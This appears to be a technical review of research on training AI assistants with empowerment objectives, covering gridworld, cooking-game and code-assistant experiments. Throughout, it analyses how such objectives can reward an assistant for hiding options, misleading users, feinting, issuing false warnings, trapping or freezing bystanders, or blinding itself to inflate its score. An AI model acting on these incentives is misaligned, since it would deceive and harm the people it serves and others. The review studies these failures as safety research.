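Goal-attainment power rewards the assistant for hiding the incompatible versions. Capacity and effective empowerment instead reward it for showing them, because both count a failed installation as one more outcome the user can bring about. An assistant trained on either of these two measures would be more open in this case, but less helpful. The result could change if a failed installation limited what the user could do afterwards.

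### What removes the incentive to hide things

Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything if it knows nothing that the user doesn't, or if it has an unlimited message channel. With such a channel, the assistant in the example could say which versions work. They still expect interference to matter in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. An assistant without a message channel can still inform people through its actions. If it visibly tries a door that it knows to be locked, the user learns that the door is locked. If it chooses not to try the door, it withholds that information, so even an assistant that only moves around a room can interfere with what people know.

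An assistant can also have an incentive to mislead users in order to learn their preferences. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a user chooses between two computers that both have ordinary processors. The assistant falsely makes one appear to specialise in graphics processing, so that the choice reveals which type the user prefers. If the user and assistant can communicate in both directions, the assistant doesn't need to do this. An assistant that ignores the user's actual goals, as Heitzig and Potham's does, would have no reason to mislead the user for this purpose.

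People's mistakes create a further incentive, even when the assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual explains which is right and how much it matters, while a short summary says only which is right. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more carefully when more is at stake. With their figures, a user who reads the summary picks the right setting 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. A user who reads the manual picks the right setting only 73% of the time when the stakes are low, and gets 3.86 on average overall. The assistant therefore does slightly better by showing the summary.

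Heitzig and Potham's robot has a similar reason to limit people's options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that it would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. A person choosing among six options gets the one they want 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With twenty options, those figures fall to 28% and 0.65 bits. The robot in their model decides how many options exist, but an assistant that could only hide options would have the same incentive, and a user who assumed the short list was complete would be wrong.

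Emmons and colleagues also simulated how this incentive varies. A user chooses one of five products, each with two qualities that add up to its value. The user sees one quality of each product. The assistant knows the other quality of some products and can hide products from the user. The researchers compared strategies that hid between zero and four products by estimating the average value of the user's choice over 30,000 trials. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything made the user worse off. The more the assistant knew, the more hiding products helped the user. When it knew the second quality of two products and the user chose almost at random, the best strategy was to hide four of the five, which left the user no choice.

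Effective empowerment would instead favour showing the user five products over showing only one. A user who picks almost at random from five has about 2.32 bits of effective empowerment, while a user who can see only one has none.

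## Helpers trained in gridworlds and cooking games

Several research groups have trained assistants on empowerment, or on proxies for it, in small simulated worlds where another program plays the user. These assistants learned to clear paths, open doors and share kitchen work without access to the user's goal. None of them could send a message, and in nearly every test the user could see everything the assistant could. An assistant in that position can still get in the user's way, but it can mislead the user only about what it will do next.

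### Moving blocks for a user with a hidden goal

Du and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld, a board of square cells on which characters move one cell at a time. The user was a simple program that always headed towards a goal cell, but blocks it couldn't move stood in its way. The assistant could move a block into any empty neighbouring cell. It could see the blocks and the user, but not the goal.

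To score a position, the assistant sampled 1,000 possible continuations, counted the different arrangements of user and blocks they ended in, and took the logarithm of that count. It assumed only that the user could step into any free neighbouring cell. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that inferred the goal from the user's moves, and with one that knew the goal. Each trial began with blocks trapping the user, either two in a corner or four in the centre, and counted as a failure if the user hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in the successful ones.

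| Assistant | User trapped in a corner | User trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
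| Maximises the variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference worked best when the assistant had only two candidate goals and one was right. With wrong candidates, or too many, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The user then waited in an adjacent cell, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither made progress. The assistant that maximised empowerment took longer but never failed.

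This user could get stuck, but it had no beliefs that could be false. It was programmed to head for the goal without predicting what the assistant would do. A mistaken belief also would not have raised the assistant's score, because the score did not depend on what the user believed.

### When the proxy rewards chance

Counting end states works on a small board, but not when positions vary continuously, because almost every simulated run then ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues therefore proposed a proxy that takes less computation, the variance of the end states (their average squared distance from the mean), and used it in a study where people landed a simulated spacecraft. Like the unpredictability proxy in the four-room example, variance can be high because of chance rather than because the person has control.

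Suppose a user in the middle of a corridor steps left or right with equal probability. On a normal floor they move one cell in the direction they chose, so the variance of their final position is 1 and they have 1 bit of empowerment. On an icy floor they slide three cells left or right at random, whichever way they stepped, so the variance is 9 but they have no empowerment. An assistant trained on the variance proxy would therefore make the floor icy if it could.

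A standard identity separates the two sources of variance:

variance of the end state = variance explained by the user's choices + average variance that remains once the choice is known

The sum is 1 + 0 for the normal floor and 0 + 9 for the icy one. The proxy measures the total, although only the first part reflects the user's control. If the second part is the same everywhere, it doesn't affect which position scores higher, so an assistant that maximises the total also maximises the user's part. Du and colleagues assume this, calling it homogeneous noise, and acknowledge that noise that varies between states would cause trouble. They describe no random movement of this kind in the block world, so their results there don't show how serious the problem is.

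Variance also favours distant options over numerous ones. If a user can reach only two cells, five steps to the left and five to the right, the variance is 25 and empowerment is 1 bit. If the user is equally likely to end up in any of the eleven cells from one end to the other, the variance falls to 10, even though empowerment rises to 3.46 bits. Even in the block world, using the proxy made the assistant slower than using true empowerment did, and occasionally led it to block the goal.

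Franzmeyer and colleagues derive a similar result for one of their proxies, the entropy of the user's later state. This entropy exceeds effective empowerment by the amount that remains once the user's actions are known, so the two are equal when the environment is deterministic.

A proxy for empowerment that measures how widely a user's final positions vary could reward an assistant for confusing people, since someone following false directions may end up in many different places. Du and colleagues' assistant had no such incentive, because its simulated users moved at random.

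### Estimating the user's influence from experience

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment from experience of what the user does. They train three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation:

- φ(*s*, *r*, *u*) represents the state, the assistant's action and the user's action.
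- φ′(*s*, *r*) represents the state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the user's.
- ψ(*g*) represents a later state *g*.

The networks learn by matching situations to what followed them. Each situation has one true partner, a state that really came later, and many false ones taken from other moments of play. Training makes the inner product of two representations (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) high for true pairs and low for false ones. The inner product φ · ψ then approximates the logarithm of how much more likely *g* is after this situation than in general, up to a constant. The inner product φ′ · ψ does the same without using the user's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between them:

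reward = φ(*s*, *r*, *u*) · ψ(*g*) − φ′(*s*, *r*) · ψ(*g*) ≈ log [P(*g* | *s*, *r*, *u*) / P(*g* | *s*, *r*)] + constant

Suppose the user is equally likely to go to either of two rooms and steps towards room B. Once we know about this step, the probability of B rises from 50% to 100%, so the reward is log₂ (1/0.5) = 1 bit. If B is the only room left open, the step doesn't change that probability, and the reward is log₂ 1 = 0. Both figures leave out the constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour scores best. The average of these logarithms is the mutual information between the user's actions and later states.

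Myers and colleagues tested this in the block world with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks, averaging over 20 training runs. With two blocks, their assistant eventually earned about as much reward as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it earned much more than the older method, which did worse than an assistant acting at random.

In a further test, the new method performed worse when the researchers left the assistant's own action out of the representations, especially with many blocks. They suggest that including the action makes the estimate of the user's influence less noisy. Performance also fell sharply when the assistant considered only its immediate reward, which is unsurprising because it may have to move several blocks before the user gains anything.

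Like any measure of effective empowerment, this reward can change when a false belief changes the user's behaviour. But Myers and colleagues give the user and the assistant the same view of the world, so the assistant can move a block but can't hide its location.

### Opening doors and blocking corridors

In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation, a locked door separated a single user from the green square it wanted to reach. The user couldn't open the door, and the assistant had to do several things in the right order to help. The assistant didn't know which square the user wanted, so it treated every open square as a possible goal.

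Training had two phases. In the first, the simulated user learned to head for each possible goal while assuming that the assistant would do whatever was worst for the user. To speed up learning, Heitzig and Potham also rewarded the user for getting closer to its goal. In the second phase, they kept the user's behaviour fixed and trained the assistant on goal-attainment power. They ran the training five times from different random starts, and in every run the assistant fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

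With one user and the paper's settings, the score at each step is −*X*^(−1.1), where *X* is roughly the number of cells the user can reach, with distant or uncertain ones counting for less. If unlocking the door raised *X* from 4 to 12, the score would rise from −0.22 to −0.065. Raising *X* by another 8 would add only about 0.03. The assistant therefore gains most by helping a user who has few options. It also gains by helping early, because the score accumulates over time.

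Five successes out of five show that the training method can find this sequence, but not that goal-attainment power was necessary, because Heitzig and Potham used one map and didn't compare the assistant with any alternative. A simple count of reachable cells would also have favoured unlocking the door and stepping aside. Their 2026 paper contains no training experiment and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

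The simulation could not have tested their prediction about false beliefs either, because that requires at least two people. The user in the grid has one false expectation, that the assistant will do its worst, but the researchers built it in. The assistant they describe could move, carry the key and unlock the door, but it could not promise the user anything.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a similar situation, in which a door blocked the user's way to an apple and stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. They first trained the user to go for the apple, then fixed its behaviour and trained the assistant on the number or entropy of the states the user could reach. They varied how many steps ahead the assistant estimated the user's options, and how much it valued later options compared with immediate ones. Only the assistants that looked further ahead and gave more weight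 to later options held the door open, so users paired with the other assistants never got the apple.

In a second grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, so the assistant only had to keep out of the way. But when it estimated the user's options over a short horizon while still valuing later ones, it blocked the entrance to the corridor. A user inside the corridor has few places to go, so the assistant scored higher by keeping the user in the open part of the board. Longer horizons solved this problem.

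Du and colleagues' method was hard to tune for both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried every horizon from 1 to 12 steps. The assistant opened the door with horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor free with horizons of 1 or 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids. Franzmeyer's team suspects the method is hard to tune because its score mixes the assistant's own freedom of movement with the user's.

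An assistant that blocks a corridor in plain view isn't deceiving anyone, but it has an incentive to keep the user out. If it could send messages, it might do this by falsely saying that the corridor was closed. Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant estimated the user's options from how the user actually moved, so its score could also rise if the user believed the lie and stayed away. A longer horizon might remove the incentive to lie, as it removed the incentive to block.

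### Cooking and foraging with a partner

In these grids, the assistant mostly cleared the way and the user walked. Cooperative games require more of both players, who have to adapt to each other. Myers and colleagues used the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated user, a program trained to imitate human players, fetched and cooked ingredients while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

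| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the user's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained on effective empowerment earned 21% more than the random assistant in the first kitchen, 40% more in the second and 32% more in the third. In Cramped Room, both older methods did much worse than the random assistant. The results for Coordination Ring come from only five training runs, and even the best assistant there earned little.

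In one example Myers and colleagues describe from Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot, then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. They explain that the assistant followed the user's lead because it was trying to increase the effect of the user's actions.

A user with a view of the whole kitchen can see where the onions are, but could still misjudge what the assistant will do next. People who play together watch each other, so a simulated user that imitates them may have learned to react to its partner's movements. The assistant could then head towards one pot so that the user goes to the other, and then turn back. Training on effective empowerment could in principle reinforce this feint.

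Myers and colleagues do not report looking for feints. The assistant's partner, a program trained by imitation, can't report its beliefs, but the researchers could have compared its responses to the assistant's movements with what the assistant did next. The game's reward wouldn't show whether the assistant feinted, because a feint that divided the work more efficiently would also raise the reward.

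Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler cooperative game in which two players can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. They trained two players together, kept one as the user and replaced the other with a new assistant. They rewarded the new assistant only for the user's "immediate choice", the entropy of the user's next move. It eventually helped the user collect about as many apples as an assistant that was rewarded for apples just as the user was.

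Immediate choice is easy to calculate because it requires only the probabilities of the user's possible next moves. It equals the entropy of the next state if each move has a certain outcome and different moves lead to different states. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions sometimes fail in the game, but they found no sign that this affected the results.

They also checked whether immediate choice rises when the user is doing well. With a cooperative partner, the user's immediate choice averaged 55.3% of its maximum, and the user's normalised reward was 94.3%. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19.1% and 4.0%. A user waiting beside an apple for help has little reason to do anything else, while a user with a good partner can choose between several apples.

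But the entropy of someone's next move measures how undecided they are, whatever the reason. The user in this game has five possible moves, so its immediate choice is at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It reaches that maximum whether all five moves look equally good or equally useless. A user who had no idea where the apples were might therefore choose at random and score 100%.

The user in the experiment could see the whole board, so the assistant couldn't create this kind of ignorance. An assistant that could hide apples or give false directions might be able to. Immediate choice would then reward it for making the user doubt things they knew, much as effective empowerment did in the two-door corridor when the user always wanted the same room.

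### What the user could not see

In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' games, a version of tag, three pursuers chased the user around a field with obstacles while three assistants tried to protect the user. The assistants could see everyone, but neither the user nor the pursuers could see the assistants. The researchers had trained the user to flee before they added the assistants, and did not train it further.

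Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded the assistants for the user's immediate choice, with a small penalty for leaving the field. The assistants learned to cut off the pursuers, who then caught the user less often than when the assistants were absent or moved at random. These assistants also protected the user better than assistants trained on the user's own reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, while the user's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches the user.

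This user couldn't see the assistants, so it fled as if nobody were protecting it. This helped the assistants if fear made the user run in useful directions, and hindered them if the user avoided routes that were now safe. The experiment can't show whether the assistants would have chosen to stay hidden, because the researchers made them invisible and gave them no way to reveal themselves. The assistants also had no way to hide the pursuers from the user.

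Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried a game without a board. At each step, the assistant received one unit of each of three resources and shared them between two users or threw them away. Each user liked two resources and tried to consume one of those two, chosen at random, whether or not it had any. With an assistant that shared out the resources at random, 34% of these attempts failed. With assistants trained on the users' choices, about 7% to 8% failed, similar to the 8% for an assistant trained directly to prevent failures.

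A user that reaches for a resource it doesn't have acts as if it had a false belief about its supplies. The assistants couldn't tell users what was there, so they reduced these mistakes by changing what the users had. The users' preferences were also fixed, so the assistants couldn't lead them to pursue something else.

Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant could raise its score by restricting its own observations, and the two-door corridor shows how. If the assistant knows that the user always wants room A, an informed user's choice carries only 0.47 bits. If the assistant instead turns its camera away from whatever reveals which room a user wants, and half of the users it has served wanted B, each door is equally likely from its point of view. The same choice then carries 1 bit, so the score more than doubles although nothing has changed for the user.

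That assistant would not have misled anyone, but it would have been rewarded for knowing less about its user. Myers and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the user and the assistant the same view. They left for later work any tests in which the user's state is only partly observable.

Yang and colleagues gave the assistant and the user different views in a later gridworld, but only of goals. The user and the bystander saw each other's goals, while an assistant trained on the user's empowerment saw neither. The assistant therefore had no private information to withhold from the user. In Ellis and colleagues' programming experiments, the assistant acts by writing text that the user reads, so it can suggest something false.

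## Gridworld tests that looked for harm to other people

The experiments described so far measured how well an assistant served its user. Disempower-Grid, a set of small gridworlds from the University of Washington, also measures what happens to a bystander in the same gridworld. It is the closest thing to a safety test of empowerment training, but its assistant can't send messages, and the experiments don't measure what the people believe.

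The study has gone through three versions. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) is a one-paragraph conference abstract reporting the finding. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), posted that November, demonstrated it in hand-designed layouts. A 2026 revision, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often the harm occurs in program-generated layouts.

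### Measuring what a bystander loses

In the revised test, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with boxes on it. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal and follow it. Neither gains or loses when the other succeeds, so any conflict between them comes from the layout and the assistant's actions.

Yang and colleagues calculate how much information each person's next three moves would carry about where that person ends up, if the person chose every move at random. They count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's figure is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

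Suppose the measure is applied to a single step, in which a bystander can move in four directions or stay put. In the open, the five moves lead to five different cells, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corridor one cell wide, three of the five moves leave the bystander in place, which gives 1.37 bits. If the assistant pushes a box into one end of the corridor, the measure falls to 0.72 bits, and if both ends are blocked, it falls to 0.

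The tests measure people who follow planned routes as if they wandered at random. Effective empowerment would be no use here. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that it is zero for anyone who pursues a known goal without any randomness, so walling in such a bystander would not reduce it.

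The drawback is that the measure does not account for what the bystander wants. If the assistant stands on the bystander's goal while the bystander is one step away in the open, the one-step figure falls only from 2.32 to 1.92 bits, although the bystander can no longer reach the goal. A box behind a bystander who is leaving a corridor lowers the figure by more, 0.65 bits, though it may not matter to the bystander. With a three-step horizon, the measure also does not detect a blocked exit four steps away. The rates that follow therefore show how often bystanders lost options, which can differ from how often they failed to reach a goal.

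### How often it happened

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts and compared empowerment training with goal inference in assistants with four levels of capability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move boxes next to it (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
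| Move any box on the board | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants trained to empower their users did less harm than those trained with goal inference at every capability level. The gap was small for assistants that had to walk up to a box and very large for the assistant that could freeze people. Greater capability had opposite effects on harm under the two objectives. The lower rates of harm under empowerment training may be partly because an assistant that can move any box has no body on the board, so it can't get in anyone's way.

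The assistants did harm by standing on a goal cell, moving boxes so that a passage became a bottleneck, leaving a person trapped, or freezing the bystander directly. Leaving someone trapped counts as a loss because the assistants are compared with one that acts at random, which will sometimes free a trapped person by accident.

In one example from the first version, the user starts hemmed into a corner and the bystander is in a hallway. The assistant pushes a box to the right, which frees the user but seals the hallway. Yang and colleagues note that the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because letting the bystander out would not have raised its score.

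They then made 110 variations of this layout by moving the key and the goals, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't push the box into position. This 96% rate is far higher than the rates in the revision, but the researchers had designed the original layout to show the effect, with a narrow hallway and a trapped user. The 400 generated layouts are better evidence of how often empowerment training causes this on small boards, though they don't show how often it would happen in a house or a hospital, which would depend on how many narrow passages people share there.

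In the first version, a weaker assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and still harmed the bystander about as much.

### Why the empowerment assistant rarely froze anyone

The most informative result is in the bottom row of the table, where both assistants could freeze the bystander but the one trained on empowerment rarely did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's assumption that the bystander moves at random. A bystander moving at random is about as likely to drift out of the user's way as into it, so freezing them gains little. If the assistant instead expects the bystander to walk through the gap the user needs, freezing them first is worthwhile.

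The good result depended on a crude model of people. With a more accurate model, the same objective could have rewarded the assistant for freezing them, so the result doesn't show that empowerment training makes an assistant considerate.

The first version supports this reading, because the assistant did learn to freeze the bystander in it. Yang and colleagues used one hand-designed layout and let the assistant freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. The assistant was scored only on the user's empowerment, and it froze the bystander more often as training went on. As it did, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

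That score also assumed that people moved at random when it counted their options, so this assumption can't be enough on its own to prevent freezing. One difference is that the first version used reinforcement learning for everyone. The user and the bystander learned to reach their goals alongside an assistant that acted at random, and the researchers then fixed their behaviour and trained the assistant with them. The assistant was therefore trained on the bystander's actual movements, even though the score assumed random ones. If the bystander kept walking into the passage, freezing it elsewhere would leave the user with more options at the next step, and training would reinforce the freezing. This explanation is only a guess, because the layouts also differed.

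If that is right, the objective isn't entirely belief-blind. The number of options a person has at a given moment doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. But an assistant trained over many steps is also rewarded for the situations people walk into, and their beliefs affect where they walk. A false warning that kept the bystander out of the passage could raise the score the same way freezing did.

### Adding the bystander to the score

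One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues first tried this by training an assistant on "joint empowerment", the sum of the two people's empowerment, in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm.

This mostly worked. According to the main text, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. An appendix instead lists a rise in 51 layouts, slightly under half, and some remaining disempowerment in the other 55. In those 55, the bystander averaged 0.59% less empowerment than with a random assistant, which was not a statistically significant difference.

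Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower with the joint empowerment assistant than with the assistant that considered only the user, while the bystander's was significantly higher. In the original layout, both people were still better off than with a random assistant. The conference abstract had described extensions of empowerment that help one person "without harming another", but the full paper questions whether joint empowerment is a good objective for an assistant whose job is to help a particular person. It also points out that the method would be hard to extend to many bystanders, because the assistant must know what each of them can do.

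An assistant that maximises the sum of people's power can still sacrifice one person for another. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives more protection because it favours whoever has less. With the simplest setting, the combined score for two people with *I*₁ and *I*₂ bits is −log₂(2^(−*I*₁) + 2^(−*I*₂)). If both start with 1 bit, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to 0. A stricter setting extends this protection to cases where three other people gain.

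The following example, which is not from either paper, compares the objectives. The user starts out trapped and the bystander has 2 bits.

| What the assistant does | User | Bystander | Sum | Heitzig and Potham's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 | −0.32 |
| Frees the user and traps the bystander | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 | −0.17 |
| Opens one exit for each of two choices per person | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |

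An assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone would trap the bystander, and so would one trained on the sum. The third option scores highest under Heitzig and Potham's formula. Without that option, trapping the bystander would score higher than doing nothing, because the formula treats everyone alike and the user would gain more empowerment than the bystander had. Training on the formula might also reduce the user's empowerment more than training on joint empowerment does. Nobody has yet trained an assistant on the formula in Disempower-Grid.

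Both remedies also protect only what is measured, which may not be useful to the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. One robot lets the person flip seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, and another lets them reach whichever goal they want. The first robot gives the person 9 bits of capacity and the second gives 3.70. By this measure, an assistant could therefore compensate a bystander with options that are worthless to them.

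### From blocked corridors to false beliefs

The training score in Disempower-Grid did not reward harming the bystander for its own sake. The researchers found the harm because they measured effects on the bystander separately. If they had recorded only the user's empowerment and success, the assistant that sealed the hallway would have appeared to perform well. An assistant that left people with false beliefs could likewise have appeared to perform well in the earlier experiments, since none of them recorded beliefs.

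Both ways of harming the bystander also have counterparts in what an assistant might say. The box in the hallway was a side effect, and an assistant that gains nothing from accuracy might be just as careless about whether its statements are true. Freezing the bystander stopped movements that lowered the score, and a false warning that stopped them would be belief steering.

Applying these results to deception is an argument by analogy. A box stays where the assistant leaves it, but a person who gets a misleading message can doubt it, check it or ask someone else. The people in Disempower-Grid follow fixed routes or habits, so they can't learn to distrust the assistant. The rates of 27% to 56% under empowerment training therefore don't show how often such an assistant would deceive anyone.

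Outside gridworlds, assistants already affect people they don't serve, often through information. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of language-model assistants built around one user. The risks they describe include exposing stored data to someone who shares the assistant, drawing sensitive conclusions about people who never used it, and mistaking another person's speech for the user's own instructions. *Who's in Charge?* suggests future research on how users may disempower one another through AI.

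Adding messages to Disempower-Grid would not be enough to detect deception, because its measure does not depend on what the bystander believes. If the assistant falsely told a bystander in an open corridor that both exits were closed, and the bystander stayed put as a result, the bystander's one-step figure would still be 1.37 bits.

Measuring how well outcomes reflect the goals people actually pursue would also not be enough. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such a measure stays the same if someone swaps the outcomes so that the person never gets what they want. Effective empowerment likewise stayed the same when the assistant lied about the two doors.

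## Language-model assistants trained to empower programmers

A programming assistant can send messages to its user, which the gridworld assistants could not do. Ellis and colleagues believe they were the first to train language-model agents on an empowerment objective. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to complete the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the programmer.

### Choosing what the assistant learns to write

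Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that is right except for one assumption, which the user then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would stop before making such an assumption.

After their procedure cuts a finished program at a random point, a language model gives each later token a probability, given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole stretch so far, which falls as the stretch gets longer. The procedure keeps the longest stretch that satisfies

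−log₂ P(stretch | text before the cut) < η

This is the same as requiring the stretch's probability to stay above a threshold of 2^(−η). Fine-tuning then trains the assistant to write that stretch when given the text before the cut.

Suppose the cut comes after "for i in", and the programmer's next four tokens were "range", "(", "n" and "-".

| Token | Its probability | Probability of the stretch so far | η = 0.32 (cut-off about 0.80) | η = 4 (cut-off 0.0625) |
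|---|---|---|---|---|
| range | 0.99 | 0.99 | Keep | Keep |
| ( | 0.98 | 0.97 | Keep | Keep |
| n | 0.9 | 0.87 | Keep | Keep |
| - | 0.4 | 0.35 | Drop | Keep |

With η = 0.32, the assistant learns to write "range(n" and stop, so the user decides whether the loop should run its full length or end early, while with η = 4 it learns to make that decision itself. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 with simulated users and 4 in their study with people, so the people worked with an assistant that had learned to write much further ahead.

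A long stretch of tokens can fall below the cut-off even if none of them is surprising on its own. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the procedure keeps 22 tokens with η = 0.32 and 275 with η = 4. If every token has a probability of 0.9, it keeps 2 tokens with η = 0.32 and 26 with η = 4.

The probabilities came from the assistant before fine-tuning, which was given the program so far but not the question the program was meant to answer. It therefore assigned a high probability to code that would come next whatever the programmer's goal, and usually a lower one to code that depended on the question. This let the method work without guessing the user's goal.

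### From effective empowerment to predictable text

Ellis and colleagues derive this rule from effective empowerment over a single step. If *X* is the next token the user would write, *F* the text to come and *s* the program so far, then

I(*X*; *F* | *s*) = H(*X* | *s*) − H(*X* | *F*, *s*) ≤ H(*X* | *s*)

Here H is entropy, and the upper limit holds because the term after the minus sign can't be negative. Computing the entropy exactly would require the probability of every token the user might have written. Ellis and colleagues instead estimate it as −log₂ of the probability of the token in the program.

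This estimate is right on average if the model's probabilities match the user's, but a single estimate can be far off. If a user writes one token 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is either 0.15 or 3.32 bits. Adding up the estimates for a stretch of tokens gives −log₂ of the stretch's probability, which the procedure compares with η.

If the total is low, the user would have had little influence by writing that text themselves, so they lose little by letting the assistant write it. But the assistant has empowered the user only if the user also has more influence after the suggestion than before it. This seems to happen in the loop example. If each token has only one alternative, the entropy of the user's next token is 0.08 bits at the cut and 0.97 bits after "range(n". That later choice also matters because it changes how many times the loop runs.

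The derivation doesn't guarantee this result, because entropy is only an upper limit on influence. If the user is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result", the next token has 1 bit of entropy, but the program does the same thing either way. The procedure can also stop even when the next token is predictable. If every token has a probability of 0.99, it stops after 22 tokens because the small surprises have added up, though the 23rd is as predictable as the others. The user then takes over with at most 0.08 bits of influence over the next step, no more than they had at the start.

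Ellis and colleagues tested whether users of the assistant wrote more programs that worked. A direct test would instead vary the user's next token at the points where the assistant stops and measure how much the finished program's behaviour changes.

### What simulated users achieved

Ellis and colleagues fine-tuned three assistants, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on 4,138 questions from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. Each question came with one attempted solution by the language model Gemma-3-27B, which also simulated the user.

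In each round, the assistant suggested some code. The simulated user judged in writing whether the suggestion was correct, accepted or rejected it, and then wrote at most ten tokens of its own. It could also submit the program, and had at most 50 rounds per problem. Only the simulated user saw the problem. The test used 554 competition problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, and a program counted as a success only if it passed every test case.

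Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with models fine-tuned on a fixed number of tokens after each cut, and with the original models, run with and without a limit on suggestion length. The table gives the share of problems solved. Standard errors are between 1 and 2 percentage points.

| Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned on next 20 tokens | Fine-tuned on next 10 tokens | Original model, up to 10 tokens | Original model |
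|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.2% | 8.6% |

They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B simulating the user and writing the training programs. Empower again did best, with success rates of 28.2%, 21.8% and 24.9% for the three assistants in the same order. The best alternatives reached 17.0%, 19.8% and 17.4%, so Empower's lead with Qwen3-8B was only 2 percentage points.

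The 2025 abstract and Ellis and colleagues' project page report an average increase of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the detailed results don't support that average. Compared with fine-tuning on the next 20 tokens, the average increase across the three assistants is 117% with Gemma as the user and 98% with Llama. The closest single result is 191%, for the Llama assistant with the Llama user. Ellis and colleagues' 2026 abstract, published at the ICML machine-learning conference, omits the 192% figure.

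Fine-tuning on 20 tokens is also a weak baseline. With Llama as the user, it made all three assistants worse than the original models, probably because it teaches an assistant to keep writing past the point where it can predict what the user wants. Empower's average increase over the original models was 122% with Gemma and 47% with Llama.

The detailed results don't include a simulated user working alone, so they don't show whether Empower helped the user solve problems or only got in the way less than the other assistants did. The same model wrote the training programs and played the user, so Empower and the other fine-tuned assistants had learned to predict the style of the programmer they would assist. The original models didn't have this advantage.

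### Counting the user's effort

Ellis and colleagues also wanted to measure how much work the assistant saved. They define a discounted pass rate, in which a failed program scores 0 and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

Writing one token lowers the user's score as much as reading five suggested ones. A user who reads 500 tokens and writes 200 before reaching a correct program scores 0.999^150, or about 0.86. If they read 2,000 and write 50, they score 0.80. The final score is the average over all problems.

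Empower had the highest discounted pass rate in every comparison. With Gemma as the user, the Llama assistant scored 0.150 after Empower training and 0.055 without it. Dividing the discounted pass rate by the ordinary one gives the average score of a correct program, which was about 0.85 with Empower and 0.86 without. The two Qwen assistants show the same pattern. Empower's advantage therefore came from more correct programs, with no sign that each one took less effort. The extra problems it solved may have been longer, which would hide some reduction in effort.

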